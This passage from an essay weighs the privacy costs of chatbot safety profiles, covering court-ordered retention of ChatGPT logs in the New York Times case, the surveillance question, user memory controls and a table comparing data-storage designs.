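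A stored transcript can also be used for a purpose that neither the user nor the company intended. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to save new outputs ended that September.

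In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations so they could look for copied journalism. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

De-identification made this disclosure easier. The magistrate judge counted it among the protections for users, along with a court order restricting who could see the logs. That may well be reasonable in a copyright dispute, where the lawyers have no interest in who the users are. But redacted chats can still reveal a lot about their writers, and people who asked a chatbot about a divorce or an overdose did not expect a newspaper's lawyers to search their words.

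The dispute also affects the designs above, because a court that can suspend the deletion of chats could also suspend the deletion of old keys or fading scores, or order a company to open a sealed key. It would struggle more to get a profile that existed only on a user's phone, or individual records that never left the hardware that totaled them.

### Is a safety profile surveillance?

Monitoring chats for signs of vulnerability is surveillance in the ordinary sense of the word. A company examines what people write, draws conclusions about their state of mind and acts on those conclusions, though most of those people are in no danger.

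A company can say that it will use the profile only for safety. This limit is worth having, but it is usually just a policy, which the company can rewrite and a court can override. "Safety" is also broad enough to cover reporting a threat to the police or closing an account, as well as offering a frightened teenager a helpline. Google's hardware makes the limit firmer because a new use requires a new program that outsiders can inspect. However, Google writes the programs, and the protection still depends on someone inspecting them.

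The company could also delete the profile quickly, which would reduce what a thief or a future owner of the company could learn. But the *New York Times* case shows that a company can't always keep a promise to delete data, and deletion can't take back an alert that has already reached a parent. Quick deletion would also have destroyed the history that both sides in the Raine case rely on.

Letting users see the profile, correct it and switch it off respects them most, but few people will keep checking what a chatbot stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT's memory in chat histories donated by 80 people. In the conversations where ChatGPT had saved something, 2,050 of 22,971 exchanges triggered an update, an average of 26 per person. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to check that many updates for mistakes.

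Users may also want to erase the information most useful for detecting that they are vulnerable. In one task in *What should AI forget?* (2026), a study of a tool for controlling chatbot memory, participants imagine telling a chatbot that they feel hurt because their partner keeps cancelling plans, and that they would rather it didn't store this. The wish is reasonable, but a series of such remarks could be the only sign that a relationship is going badly wrong. Giving users control can also give it to a violent partner, who can demand to see a profile or have it switched off, just as they can demand a password.

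These replies justify a small profile that fades within weeks, changes only how the chatbot answers, and can be switched off by an adult, but not a long, searchable record of users' worst moments. The table compares the designs on that basis. It treats both users who return with new episodes and people whom other users write about as repeat targets.

| Design | Minors | People in crisis | Repeat targets | What a thief could get from the company |
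|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's result, stored without the text | Good, if the chat or account reveals age | Good, but nobody can recheck mistakes | Good for users if a code links the results; poor for people others name | A sortable list of flagged users |
| Noisy totals from sealed hardware | Counts only | Counts only | Counts only | Totals |
| Pseudonym with a monthly key | Weak, since age often takes a long history to infer | Fair, but misses declines that cross a key change | Fair for users; none for people others name | Coded text, linked for a month |
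| Pseudonym with a yearly key | Fair | Good | Good for users; none for people others name | Coded text, linked for a year and easier to trace |
| Age band and other coarse traits | Good, if the band is right | Weak alone | Weak alone | Small groups, or one person if the traits combine |
| Fading score on a server | None | Good for recent declines; poor for past attempts | Fair for episodes close together | One number and one date per user |
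| Profile kept on the phone | Good on a child's own phone | Good until the phone is lost or shared | Risky if an abuser can open the phone | No profiles |
| Sealed relinking | Good for problems that can wait | Usually too slow | Good for users who need a warning | Coded text, but no names without both halves of the key |
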